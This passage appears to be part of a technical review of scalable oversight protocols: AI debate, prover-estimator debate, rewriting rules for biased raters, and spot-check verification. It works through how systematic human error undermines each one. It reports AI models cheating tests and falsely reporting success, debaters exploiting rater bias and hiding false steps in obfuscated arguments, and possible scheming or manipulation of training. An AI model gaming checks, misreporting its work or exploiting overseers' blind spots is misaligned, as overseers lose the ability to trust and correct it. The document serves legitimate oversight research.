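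The following calculation is an added illustration, not a result from the paper. Suppose all 23 inspected bits were human answers, each independently wrong 5% of the time. All 23 would be right with probability 0.95²³, or 31%. If nine people answered each question and the majority decided, the error rate per question would fall to about 1 in 30,000, and all 23 results would be right 99.9% of the time. That would take 207 answers instead of 23.

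The 31% figure is pessimistic for the protocol, because 20 of the 23 bits only spell out the number of a gate, which a computer can read. If the other three were human answers, all three would be right 86% of the time even without voting. A larger computation needs more bits to identify the disputed gate, but the number of human judgements stays fixed, and judging that gate takes no more effort.

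### When raters share a bias

With enough answers, the verifier's check establishes very precisely what people would say. If raters share a bias, however, their average converges to the biased value, and the verifier confirms it.

Suppose the caffeine study is small but sound. Almost all specialists would say it has no clear flaw, but 75% of ordinary raters call it flawed because they mistake a small sample for a faulty method. If challenged, Alice wins if she stated 75% but loses if she stated 5%, even though 5% is in line with the specialists and she is right about the study. With 288 raters she is almost certain to lose, and asking 20 million makes the loss even more certain. Training on such debates would reward the system for predicting the raters' mistake. The study would then stay out of the analysis, as would every other small study that raters misjudged in the same way.

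The theorem allows this because it treats whatever M accepts, given H's answers, as true. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a less technical account of the work, describes the aim as producing the same training incentives as unlimited human judgement would.

The Lipschitz condition gives some protection against bias if the bias is small on every question. It compares H with any other oracle, including an imaginary one that answers without bias. If H is never more than one percentage point away from the unbiased oracle and K is 1, M's chance of accepting changes by less than one point, whether the differences are random or all in the same direction. But this limit depends on the largest difference on any question. In the caffeine example, the difference is 70 points on one study, so the guarantee puts almost no limit on how far the result can change, even if people judge every other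 study perfectly.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a protocol's tolerance for noise also leaves room for debaters to introduce small, consistent slants of their own.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say their protocol handles random variation in human answers, but they leave bias to future work, since debaters may exploit questions that human judges systematically get wrong. In one version of the problem, they ask whether debate can still verify a computation when people are wrong on a limited set of questions and nobody knows which ones.

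## Debate when humans are wrong on unknown questions

Brown-Cohen and colleagues left the problem of systematic errors open in 2023 and asked about two cases. The oracle might be wrong on an arbitrary but limited subset of questions, or it might make arbitrary errors on randomly selected questions.

Human errors are much easier to guard against when they fall on a random subset of questions, because humans will rarely be wrong on all of several questions about the same point. If the subset is arbitrary, it may include all of those questions. Human errors are often closer to the arbitrary case, because one misunderstanding can affect every question on a topic.

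### The assumption of good human input

Buhl and colleagues make three main assumptions in their 2025 safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. One is good human input, meaning that people's answers, or a model's simulation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough "over the relevant distribution of human-judged queries". The other two are that debaters do not hold back winning strategies during training, and that neither debater can win with a false argument whose flaw is too hard to find.

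The version that UK AISI posted online divides this assumption into two limits, one on how far people's answers depart from reality and one on how far the simulation departs from people's answers. Trial debates could provide evidence for the first. In mathematics, researchers could compare people's judgements with known answers, but the results might not carry over to fields where nobody knows the answer. In those fields, researchers can only look for known biases. No one has established how low the error must be.

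The safety case reduces the problem by limiting the system to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and excluding value judgements, on which people may be more biased. It also suggests letting debaters block kinds of claims that people are likely to get wrong.

### Letting Bob rewrite some answers

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, develops that suggestion into a protocol. It relies on an explicit assumption about human error, which he calls claim G:

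H is wrong on at most an ε-fraction of questions x drawn from μ.

Here μ is a probability distribution over questions and ε is a number between 0 and 1. The assumption doesn't specify which questions people get wrong. Irving hopes other methods can handle errors when it is known where they occur. For instance, if lawyers are known to misread double negatives, a developer can reword the double negatives.

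Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob also chooses a classifier R, which assigns 1 to the questions he rejects and 0 to the rest. Two rules govern his choice:

- Rewrite: if the debate puts a question x to H and R(x) = 1, Bob can replace the answer with any other.
- Infrequent: the probability that R(x) = 1, for x drawn from μ, must be at most ε.

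If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her statement survives every rewriting that these rules allow.

Let E be the set of questions that people get wrong. If claim G holds, E is small enough that one of Bob's options is to reject exactly those questions, which restores the right answers. Alice therefore cannot win with an argument that works only because people are mistaken. This protection requires Bob, but not the developer, to know which questions are in E.

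Bob can also replace right answers with wrong ones, so Alice may lose even when her statement is true, and her loss shows only that she had no sufficiently robust argument. In a comment on UK AISI's research agenda, Irving describes the aim as a protocol that detects whether changing some ε-fraction of answers could flip the result, and reports uncertainty if so. A developer could do this by running debates on both the statement and its negation, and reporting uncertainty if neither is defended successfully.

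Suppose Alice supports a statement with 20 questions, each with probability 0.1% under μ, and ε is 0.5%, so Bob can rewrite five answers. If the statement requires all 20 answers to be yes, changing one defeats it. If it requires a majority and people answer yes to 16, Bob can only reduce the count to 11 against 9, and Alice still wins. If people had answered yes to only 15, he could have forced a tie.

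The outcome also depends on how common the questions are. If each had probability 0.02%, Bob could rewrite all 20, and even a unanimous majority would fail. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead defines robustness by the share of wrong answers among the questions asked during a computation, so a question's rarity under μ makes no difference.

### Natural and induced distributions

The distribution μ could be natural (the questions people ordinarily meet) or induced (the questions trained debaters put to them). Irving stresses that the two can differ enormously. People might be wrong on 1% of natural questions but on nearly all induced ones, because debaters have learned to steer towards that 1%.

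A moderate preference for misleading questions is enough to cause trouble. Suppose debaters are w times as likely to pick a question that people get wrong as one they get right, compared with how often each comes up naturally. If people are wrong on 1% of natural questions, their error rate in debates is:

0.01w / (0.01w + 0.99)

This comes to about 9% for w = 10, 50% for w = 100 and 91% for w = 1,000. But if debaters never make any question more than k times as common as it is naturally, the error rate is at most kε. Evidence about natural questions would therefore be useful, though weaker, if there were a limit on how far debaters could shift the distribution.

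The wording around a question can mislead people too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one AI-written debate about a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon or extra length. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), though the effect of any single style was too uncertain to establish. The researchers used only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulative side and none towards the other. The experiment did not train the debaters, but training could select for persuasive wording far more strongly than this filtering did.

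Choosing the induced distribution as μ has the advantage that developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, whereas they may not know the natural distribution. But the induced distribution changes as the debaters learn, so an error rate measured early in training may be out of date by the end. With either choice of μ, claim G remains an assumption.

In the discussion of the safety case on UK AISI's post, Wei Dai, who writes about philosophical problems in AI safety, raised a related worry that debaters might present people with kinds of questions they had never considered. People might then give confused answers, or need long philosophical reflection to answer well. Irving agreed with much of this and proposed looking for protocols that assume people are mostly right on natural questions and report uncertainty when a debate moves too far from such questions.

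Irving compared the situation to Newtonian physics, which works well within limits that physicists could recognise before they had relativity or quantum mechanics. Debaters might likewise show that a question is beyond human judgement, even if they could not convey the correct answer. Dai doubted that people could formally describe where their philosophical theories hold. He also thought that relying on flawed theories would be disastrous if adversaries could exploit them. Irving conceded that his approach would limit what people could use AI for, and that it would fail if competition required the answers it withheld.

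### Representing Bob's choices with a snapshot

Bob's classifier must cover every question the debate could put to H, which is far too many to list. Irving therefore represents it with a saved copy of Bob, named Cliff:

1. The debate starts with a question x.
2. The overseer takes a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff. For any question y, Cliff can state whether to reject the human answer.
3. The overseer draws sample questions from μ and checks that Cliff does not reject too many.
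4. Alice and Bob debate, and Bob can set the answer to any question that Cliff rejects.

The overseer resets Cliff to the snapshot before each use, so Cliff's decisions cannot depend on earlier questions. Like cross-examination, the method consults a copy that has not seen the rest of the exchange. Alice and Bob both act after the snapshot and can take Cliff's decisions into account.

The check on Cliff uses no human answers. It needs roughly 3,100 sample questions to tell a rejection rate of 0.5% from one of 1%, with a 5% chance of error in each direction. But the overseer can draw those samples only if they know μ.

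If Bob's choices are fixed in advance, Alice has some room to respond. Suppose she has six separate arguments, each of which needs its own 20 answers to be yes. A single rejection spoils an argument, but Bob has only five rejections, so he can spoil at most five arguments and Alice can use the sixth.

However, Cliff has to work out before the debate which questions to reject anywhere in the tree of possible arguments, which Irving thinks could be very hard. Cliff might instead make these decisions gradually as the debate moves down the tree, giving each branch a share of the rejection budget. But the same question can come up in different branches. If the meaning of clause 14 matters to both the payment dispute and the delivery dispute, rejecting that answer counts against the budget only once but affects both branches. Irving does not know how to divide the budget in such cases.

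Realistic debaters also have limited computing power, so Bob can reject only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently. The questions people actually get wrong may not form such a set. Irving suspects that some useful guarantee would still hold, but he is not confident.

It remains an open problem how debate can work when humans are wrong on some questions and we don't know which ones. In prover-estimator debate, one system breaks a claim into sub-claims and the other, the estimator, assigns them probabilities. UK AISI's list of research problems, *Computational Complexity Theory*, includes whether the estimator could block questions that exploit human bias. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lets one debater object to an argument that depends too heavily on a few sub-claims, but it still relies on a human to judge the final sub-claim correctly.

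### Checking and choosing ε

In a comment on Irving's post, Dai asked how anyone could verify ε by experiment when many of the important questions have no known answer to check people's answers against. Irving replied that more resources sometimes produce more accurate answers, so a team of specialists with plenty of time could re-examine a sample of questions, provided the developer knows which distribution to sample from.

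If ordinary raters and specialists agreed on all of 598 randomly chosen questions, a developer could be 95% confident that they disagree on less than 0.5% of questions. An audit of this size is affordable, but it measures disagreement rather than error, so it would miss any misreading that specialists share with the raters.

People's confidence may not reveal the missing errors either. AISI lists weighting ratings by the rater's confidence as a possible way to improve training. But the 36 people who supervised AI coding agents in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) were about equally confident on every task, even though their success at finding defects varied substantially. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect.

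Irving's other suggestion was to keep the protocol competitive by raising ε until it began to obstruct useful work, such as AI safety research, and then lowering it slightly. He admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error rate that the work can tolerate, which may be lower than the rate at which people are wrong. In the earlier example, Alice's majority of 16 to 4 holds at ε = 0.5% but fails at 1%, when Bob can rewrite ten answers. If people are wrong on 1% of questions and the developer chooses 0.5% to keep such arguments usable, the protocol's guarantee no longer applies, and the developer could not tell this from the debate.

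Dai also offered an analogy with the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program ever stops. Suppose an oracle answers such questions and μ gives every program equal weight. If Alice wants to show that a program T halts and has no proof of her own, she must rely on the oracle's answers. Only a tiny fraction of those answers bear on T, so Bob can change all the ones that do. Dai suggested that Alice would then have a very hard time, though he was unsure how relevant the analogy was. Irving's reply addressed only how to set ε.

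The analogy is a serious problem for debates about particular cases if μ covers everything people are ordinarily asked. Questions about one contract make up a tiny share of that distribution, so Bob could rewrite every answer about the contract and stay far below his 0.5% budget. Alice could rely on common questions, such as how courts usually treat liability caps, because rewriting those answers would use more of Bob's budget. She would still need to connect the general rules to clause 14, and Bob could rewrite that connection unless a computer could check it.

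A developer could avoid this by measuring ε separately for each debate, using only the questions that might arise in it. Twenty questions about the contract could then have a substantial effect on ε. However, this requires the stronger assumption that people are right on nearly all the relevant questions in every debate, not just on average across debates. That assumption is least likely to hold on unfamiliar or disputed topics, where oversight matters most.

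Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that human error needs a much more complex theory that separates causes such as tiredness and haste from deliberate manipulation. A single ε ignores these differences, which is useful when nobody knows where people go wrong. But if developers know that tired raters make more mistakes, shorter shifts could lower the error rate before the protocol has to deal with it.

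### Mistakes that survive review

Bowkis and colleagues argued in May 2026 that when people reward research that looks correct, training removes the mistakes they notice, so the remaining errors are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to see them. AI systems may also make mistakes unlike human ones. For example, an AI system doing research might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human reviewer might not think to check for that.

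Training on reviewers' feedback can leave mostly the flaws they tend to miss. Suppose AI-written papers contain 100 obvious flaws and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, or 100 of the 200. If training eliminates every flaw they caught, 10 obvious and 90 subtle ones remain. At the same rates, the reviewers would find only 18 of these.

The papers are still better than before, with half as many flaws. This selection makes reviewers' approval less informative about the remaining errors, but it does not by itself make the work less accurate. Accuracy gets worse if training also creates new subtle flaws, for example because reviewers rate papers higher when they overstate their results. The remaining flaws may also be more dangerous than those removed. UK AISI warns that a sufficiently advanced model could strategically control which cases fail,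 so a low overall error rate would not guarantee safety.

Bowkis and colleagues cite several examples of AI producing misleading work. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These results show that models sometimes produce misleading work when a task is too hard, but they are weaker evidence that errors concentrate where reviewers miss them, because the evaluators detected the behaviour. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

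AI judges provide a clearer example of a shared weakness that training could exploit. *OSReward* (2026) tested models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. In every family of judges, the most common error was accepting unfinished work as complete. Across all judges, wrongful acceptances outnumbered wrongful rejections three to one. An agent trained on these judges' verdicts could learn to stop early. Developers who know about this weakness can try to correct it directly, for instance by telling judges to verify completion, whereas the ε-assumption is meant for errors that nobody has located.

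Debate also gives Bob an incentive to find subtle flaws and point them out, whereas a reviewer working alone has to find them. Training then favours flaws that Bob misses or that people fail to recognise even after Bob explains them, and there may be far fewer of these. Bowkis and colleagues' argument therefore applies less directly to debate than to ordinary review, but it still applies to whatever misleads the judge after both sides have spoken.

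It is also strongest where people can't discover mistakes safely. In physics, later experiments often correct errors. But if people wrongly conclude that an AI system is safe, they might discover the mistake only after the system has been deployed and caused serious harm.

### Evidence that only looks independent

Bowkis and colleagues identify another problem, which can arise even if each paper is sound. Suppose an AI system has written ten papers, each with some evidence that its successor is not scheming (secretly pursuing its own goal). If all ten assume the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten may fail at once.

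Suppose the chance of scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers, and each paper halves the odds. Ten independent papers would reduce the chance to about 0.1%. But suppose that, after the results are in, there is a 20% chance that the theory behind all ten papers is wrong, in which case they provide no information. The overall chance of scheming is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 10%. Ten more papers based on the same theory would leave it at about 10%.

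Such links can come from AI systems that share training data, reviewers who share biases, or research methods that share assumptions. They can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it could not becomes unreliable at once. Reviewers could keep the links manageable by relying on a few key papers, but if an AI system selects those papers, the reviewers must trust its selection.

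Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate and other current protocols have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain answers that are linked like this. Their criticism only partly applies to Irving's proposal, which does not assume that human errors are independent because it lets Bob rewrite any set of answers within his budget. If one misconception spoils five of the 20 answers in the earlier example, Alice's majority of 16 to 4 is still safe. If it spoils seven, the errors exceed ε and the guarantee no longer holds.

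The ten papers present a different problem, because people may correctly judge that each one supports the conclusion while the rule that combines them is wrong. Rewriting a few answers will not reveal this mistake if the debaters have already agreed to count the papers as independent. The protocol could require Alice to state their independence as a separate claim, which Bob could challenge or, if his budget allowed, rewrite. That would prevent false confidence, but the whole argument would then depend on one answer, and many sound arguments based on several sources would fail too.

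Researchers can measure how correlated errors are when they have many cases with known answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) examined panels of repeated judgements by the same AI model. On two sets of test questions, predictions of panel accuracy that assumed independent errors were off by a median of 7.8 and 9.3 percentage points. Allowing for the measured correlation reduced this to less than one point. Researchers assessing whether a new AI system is scheming have no such set of known answers from which to estimate the correlation. Bowkis and colleagues suggest first testing AI systems on forecasts of linked events, where the outcomes show whether a system combined the evidence correctly.

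## Arguments that survive a few wrong answers

An argument that depends on every step fails if any step is wrong. In a debate, a dishonest debater can exploit this by hiding one false step among thousands to support a false conclusion, and the opponent may be unable to find it. Several protocols from 2026 therefore rely on arguments whose conclusions would still hold if a few answers were wrong.

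### How debaters hide a flaw

Barnes and colleagues wanted judges of their human debates about physics to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. In one debate, the question was whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. After each round, the debate continued on one disputed claim, so the judge only had to settle a narrow question. But an argument counted as correct if the other debater could not show a flaw in it. A dishonest debater could exploit this rule by making an argument so large that nobody could find the mistake.

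In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe the obfuscated arguments problem, in which both debaters know that an argument's conclusion is false but neither knows which step is wrong. As far as the researchers could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they were studying.

For example, suppose Alice claims in a debate with Bob that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to start factoring the number to say which. Whichever range he picks, Alice can divide it into ten smaller ones.

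The same trick works for other false conclusions. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a claim A that she thinks has an even chance of being true. She then argues that A is true, and that if A is true then F is true. An if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so exactly one of these two steps is wrong. It is the first step if A is false and the second if A is true. She can split each step again with other claims she is unsure about, which gives four steps with one mistake, then eight. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, each equally likely to be the false one.

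Honest arguments can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano mapped out one that had about 30 steps before they were halfway through, and an error in any of many steps could have undermined the whole argument. To side with the honest debater on the final steps, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure, which they thought was probably unreasonable. Human error makes this worse. If a judge is wrong about 1% of steps, checking one of Alice's 1,024 steps at random is about ten times as likely to hit a sound step that the judge wrongly rejects as to hit the false one.

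Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if checking its steps at random would expose a flaw, so it must be short, or robust enough that it fails only when many of its steps are wrong. They believed that no such argument exists for many important decisions, which would limit every protocol described below.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem because Alice writes out all of M, and Bob can run M himself to find the false step. This doesn't work when M is too long for either of them to run.

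### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require Bob to find the false step. Alice, the prover, breaks a question into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes.
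2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into q sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The protocol draws a set of answers from Bob's probabilities, works out what they imply for the question above, and compares the result with his earlier figure. Alice gains the difference if she named the right direction and loses it if she named the wrong one.
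5. Alice picks a sub-claim, and the debate repeats steps 2 to 4 on it.
6. At the last level, a person answers the question, and the protocol compares Bob's probability with that answer.

Alice also gets a small reward at the start if her answer matches one drawn from Bob's opening probability. The stakes then grow at every level and are highest for the comparison with the human answer.

Obfuscation no longer gives a debater an advantage. Suppose Alice has hidden one false sub-claim among ten and neither debater can tell which it is. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one for a person to judge and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero.

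### What stability demands

The protocol works for true claims only if Alice can find a stable way to support them. A set of sub-claims is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing when each answer has at most a probability ε of changing. If Alice needs all ten of her sub-claims and all ten are true, ρ is 10. This is because making one of them false, picked at random, gives each only a 10% chance of being false, but the conclusion always fails.

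A dishonest Bob can use this to defeat a true claim. Suppose Alice correctly answers yes, supports her answer with ten sub-claims that must all be true, and supports each of those with ten more. The protocol uses ρ = 4, so the stakes grow fourfold at each level. Bob first gives "yes" a probability of 0%. He then gives each sub-claim 90% and says that exactly one is false, which is consistent with his 0%. At the next level he gives each claim 99%, which is consistent with the 90%. When a person confirms the last claim, Bob is off by only one percentage point and Alice gains 0.01. If Bob had been honest, she would have received the opening reward of 1/4³, or about 0.016, so she earns about as much as a prover who is right 64% of the time, even though all her claims were true.

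If Alice's argument had been 4-stable, Bob could have shrunk his error by at most a factor of four at each level. Because the stakes grow, he would then have lost more by lying than he gained.

False claims lose whether or not the argument is stable. If it is unstable, an honest Bob can assign a little doubt to each sub-claim, just as the dishonest Bob did, and Alice cannot show that any of his figures is unreasonable. The protocol cannot distinguish a true unstable argument from a false one, so it rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety.

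The guarantee against false claims holds only on average over the questions used in training, so Alice may still get away with some false answers. It also requires a good enough Bob. The proof shows that one exists by starting from uniform guesses and adjusting them whenever Alice can tell them from the truth. Nobody could carry out this procedure, because each adjustment requires knowing the truth, so training would have to find a suitable Bob. The bound on his computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims. For ten sub-claims, this factor is about a billion.

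### The correction of July 2026

The first preprint, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability by limiting changes in the conditional probabilities of sub-claims, meaning how likely each is to be true given the answers to others. The July 2026 version instead limits changes in marginal probabilities, meaning how likely each is to be true on its own. Three researchers who joined as authors found and corrected the error.

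In Bob's lie about the ten sub-claims, each marginal probability is only 10 points from the truth. If the ten errors were independent, all ten sub-claims would still be true 35% of the time, but Bob links the errors so that this probability is zero. His figures therefore imply that if the first nine sub-claims are true, the tenth is certainly false, which is 100 points off. A definition based on conditional probabilities would not count this as a small change, so it would not require the argument to withstand it.

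The first preprint also proposed making arguments stable by supporting each sub-claim with independent pieces of evidence and taking the majority. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* examines what happens when the evidence is not independent. It notes that the preprint had already acknowledged that independence "cannot be verified via calls to the oracles". The July 2026 version leaves this method out.

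Alice must therefore find redundant support herself. If she has written a computer program, she might supply enough tests that her case does not depend on any single one. Mathematical proofs are harder to support this way, because one false step can invalidate a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checked proofs for mathematical sub-claims and using debate for the rest.

### Spot checks with a single prover

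Debate assumes that the two AI systems are equally capable and that one of them is honest. Chen, Kalai and Xi remove the second system in *How to Avoid Debate*. One prover carries out the computation, and the verifier checks a random sample of the human answers used in the computation.

Their protocol requires the computation to be ε-robust, which means that its output stays the same even if any ε-fraction of the answers it receives are changed. (This is not Irving's ε, which covers all the questions under μ.) The main version has three steps:

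1. The prover runs the computation, lists every question and answer, and sends the verifier a short cryptographic code that fixes the list. The prover cannot alter an entry later without detection.
2. The prover uses a second cryptographic method to show that the computation accepts, given the answers on the list. This takes no human answers.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, puts those questions to people, and rejects if any answer differs from the list.

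If at most an ε-fraction of the entries are false, robustness ensures that the output is right anyway. If more are false, all the checks miss them with probability at most

(1 − ε)^(2/ε) ≤ e⁻² ≈ 13.5%

For ε = 1%, this takes 200 human answers, whether the list has 10,000 entries or ten million. About 460 answers would reduce the chance of missing the problem to 1%.

The protocol relies on the prover lacking the computing power to break the cryptography. Chen, Kalai and Xi also give a version that is secure against a prover with unlimited computing power. This version needs more human answers when the computation runs in stages and each stage's questions depend on earlier answers. The number of human answers is then roughly proportional to the number of stages divided by ε.

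### Making a computation robust

Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing a question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This handles occasional random mistakes well but helps much less against changes concentrated in one place.

Suppose M accepts a contract only if all 100 clauses are sound, and asks nine people about each clause. If everyone says yes to everything, changing five answers about one clause reverses the outcome. M can therefore withstand any four changes among its 900 answers, so ε is about 0.44%. The verifier then needs 450 checks, whereas asking one person about each clause would take only 100 answers. Asking more people about each clause increases the number of changes needed to reverse the outcome, but also the total number of answers, and ε never reaches 0.5%.

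Redundancy reduces the number of checks needed far more when the conclusion does not depend on any single item. If M asks whether most of 999 papers support a claim, and people say that 666 do, any 166 of their answers could change and a majority would still support it. That makes ε about 16.6%, and about 12 checks are enough. Chen, Kalai and Xi leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust and how to describe formally when redundancy makes them robust.

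Without robustness, a single prover cannot save much human time in general. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) studied an oracle whose answers are random, so knowing some reveals nothing about the others. They proved that no protocol can verify every t-step computation that uses this oracle while asking it far fewer than t questions. This holds even if the verifier can question the prover repeatedly and the prover has limited computing power.

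One wrong answer can change the output of some computations, such as one that reports whether the number of yes answers is odd. If the prover lies about one answer out of 1,000, the output is wrong, and a verifier who checks 100 answers at random misses the lie 90% of the time. An honest second debater who had run the computation could point to the false answer, so the argument doesn't have to tolerate wrong answers if the computation is short enough for that debater to run.

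The other exception depends on the oracle instead of the computation. If the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of low degree, the verifier needs only one query. The prover encodes its questions as one polynomial and its answers as another. Two different polynomials of degree D can agree on at most D points, so if the prover's answers are wrong anywhere, they are wrong at almost every point of a very large number system, and checking one random point will almost certainly expose the error. With degree one million and 2¹²⁸ possible points, the chance of missing the error is about 3 in 10³³.

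Chen, Kalai and Xi consider oracles such as databases, which standard methods can extend into polynomials. A person could not answer a query at the random point, because it does not correspond to any real question. Like self-correcting programs, the method needs an algebraic structure that nobody has found in human judgement.

### Objecting to a fragile argument

Li and colleagues keep the second debater, Bob, but give him an easier job than finding the false step or estimating probabilities. He only has to understand how Alice's conclusion depends on her sub-claims.

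Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. The debaters have agreed in advance on a rule for combining these answers, such as a majority vote. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to wrong answers, and if the sensitivity exceeds a fixed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he draws one sub-claim at random, with a higher probability for those that matter more, and the debate continues on it. At the last level a person answers the question, and Alice wins if her answer matches theirs.

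The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity. Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that every set of changes that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity ρ is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

ρ = min Σ tᵢ

Bob then draws each sub-claim with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers form a set that reverses it. The weight of that set is at least 1, so Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of drawing a sub-claim she answered falsely. Prover-estimator debate uses the same ρ.

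Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that is true if most published papers support it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at least one sixth of all the papers must be ones she has misreported as supportive. Bob draws only from the two thirds, so his chance of picking a misreported paper is at least (1/6)/(2/3), or one in four, and ρ is 4. Now suppose there are 99 papers and she says that 50 support the claim. A single mistake would reverse the majority, and it could be in any of the 50. Bob has no shortcut, and ρ is 50. The following figures for 99 papers come from the same calculation:

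| Papers Alice says support the claim | False reports needed to reverse the majority | ρ | Chance that one draw finds a false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 18% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |

Bob can also check more efficiently than a single-prover protocol, which spot-checks papers uniformly, because he chooses which papers to check. If a two-thirds majority can withstand changes to one sixth of the answers, checking a random paper has about a one-in-six chance of exposing a false majority. Bob raises this to one in four by checking only papers that Alice says support the claim.

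The reduction in human judgments multiplies with each level of the argument. With 99 sub-claims at each of three levels, people would have to judge 99³, or 970,299, claims to check the full argument. With ρ = 4 at each level, one debate catches a false conclusion with probability at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64, and needs one human answer. Running 293 debates catches it at least 99% of the time. If the argument instead required every sub-claim to be true, ρ would be 99 and Bob could do no better than search the full argument.

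This guarantee applies to each question separately, and Bob can use the same strategy whatever Alice does. An honest Alice always wins if she can answer the sub-claims correctly and split the question so that ρ stays low at every level. She still loses on a true claim if she has only a 50-to-49 majority for it.

### Why 64 is close to the limit

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions. A checker must ask at least (1 − 2δ)ρᵈ questions, where d is the number of levels, to be right with probability 1 − δ whatever the human answers are. For ρ = 4, d = 3 and δ = 10%, that is at least 52 questions. The bound applies even if the checker can see the whole argument and has help from an honest Bob, as long as the final questions are all different.

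The proof constructs a second set of human answers that reverses the conclusion but differs from the first only on questions the checker rarely asks. If the checker asks m questions, its chance of detecting the difference is at most m/ρᵈ.

The count includes questions that Bob puts to his own model of human judgement. Doubly-efficient debate can settle the same argument with one real human answer, but Bob must first work through the 970,299 final questions himself.

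Theoretical work on debate has treated human judgement as a black box that returns only an answer. Li and colleagues conclude that protocols must relax this assumption to handle more delicate arguments. They doubt that anyone could relax it completely, since that would mean reading the code behind human judgement, but relaxing it partially might help. The proof changes some answers while leaving all the others the same. If researchers knew, for example, that people who misjudge one kind of study also misjudge another, some of the resulting combinations of answers would be impossible, and the bound might no longer apply.

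### When the human answers are wrong

These theorems limit the damage AI systems can do with false sub-claims. They assume the human oracle is correct and deterministic, so an honest Alice wins by giving the answers people will give, even when those answers are wrong.

Robustness can still protect against some human error. Suppose people answer a fixed list of questions for M and get a fraction β of them wrong. If M is ε-robust and β is no more than ε, correcting those answers would not change M's output. In the example of 999 papers, people could be wrong about any 166 of them, even if nobody knew which, and the majority would still be right. Lies by the prover do not reduce the amount of human error M can tolerate, because the spot checks compare the prover's list with people's answers, while β measures how often those answers are wrong.

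Random noise requires a further change to the protocol. If each human answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, an honest Alice has a 95% chance of losing at least one of her 293 debates. A rule that rejects her after a single loss would therefore reject most true claims. Taking the majority of five answers at the end of each debate would reduce her chance of losing any debate to about 0.3%, but would require 1,465 answers in total.

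The effect of systematic errors depends on where they fall. Suppose that in the three-level argument, every true claim has 66 true sub-claims out of 99 and every false claim has 33. If people are wrong about a random 10% of the final claims, or about 97,000 of them, the conclusion would almost certainly still be correct, because a true claim just above the bottom level would still have about 63 of its 99 sub-claims judged true.

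But 4,913 mistakes, about 0.5% of the total, can reverse the conclusion if they fall in the right places. Seventeen mistakes overturn a claim one level up, 17 overturned claims overturn one at the next level, and 17 of those overturn the conclusion.

Systematic errors can concentrate this way because they share a cause. Suppose 66 of 99 papers appear to support a claim, but 20 of them use a faulty statistical test that people wrongly accept. Only 46 really support the claim, which is less than a majority. Bob still calculates ρ as about 4, because he works from Alice's stated answers and the voting rule, and neither shows which answers would be wrong for the same reason. If he draws one of the 20 faulty papers, the human judge confirms that it supports the claim. To overturn that answer, Bob would need something like Irving's rewriting rule, which would help only if questions about such papers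 were rare enough to fit his budget.

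## How errors grow in amplification and recursive reward modelling

A debate can end in a single human judgement because it follows one line of argument. Amplification uses the answers of a team of assistants, each of which may have learned from an earlier team. When a conclusion depends on every answer, adding assistants makes an error in the conclusion more likely.

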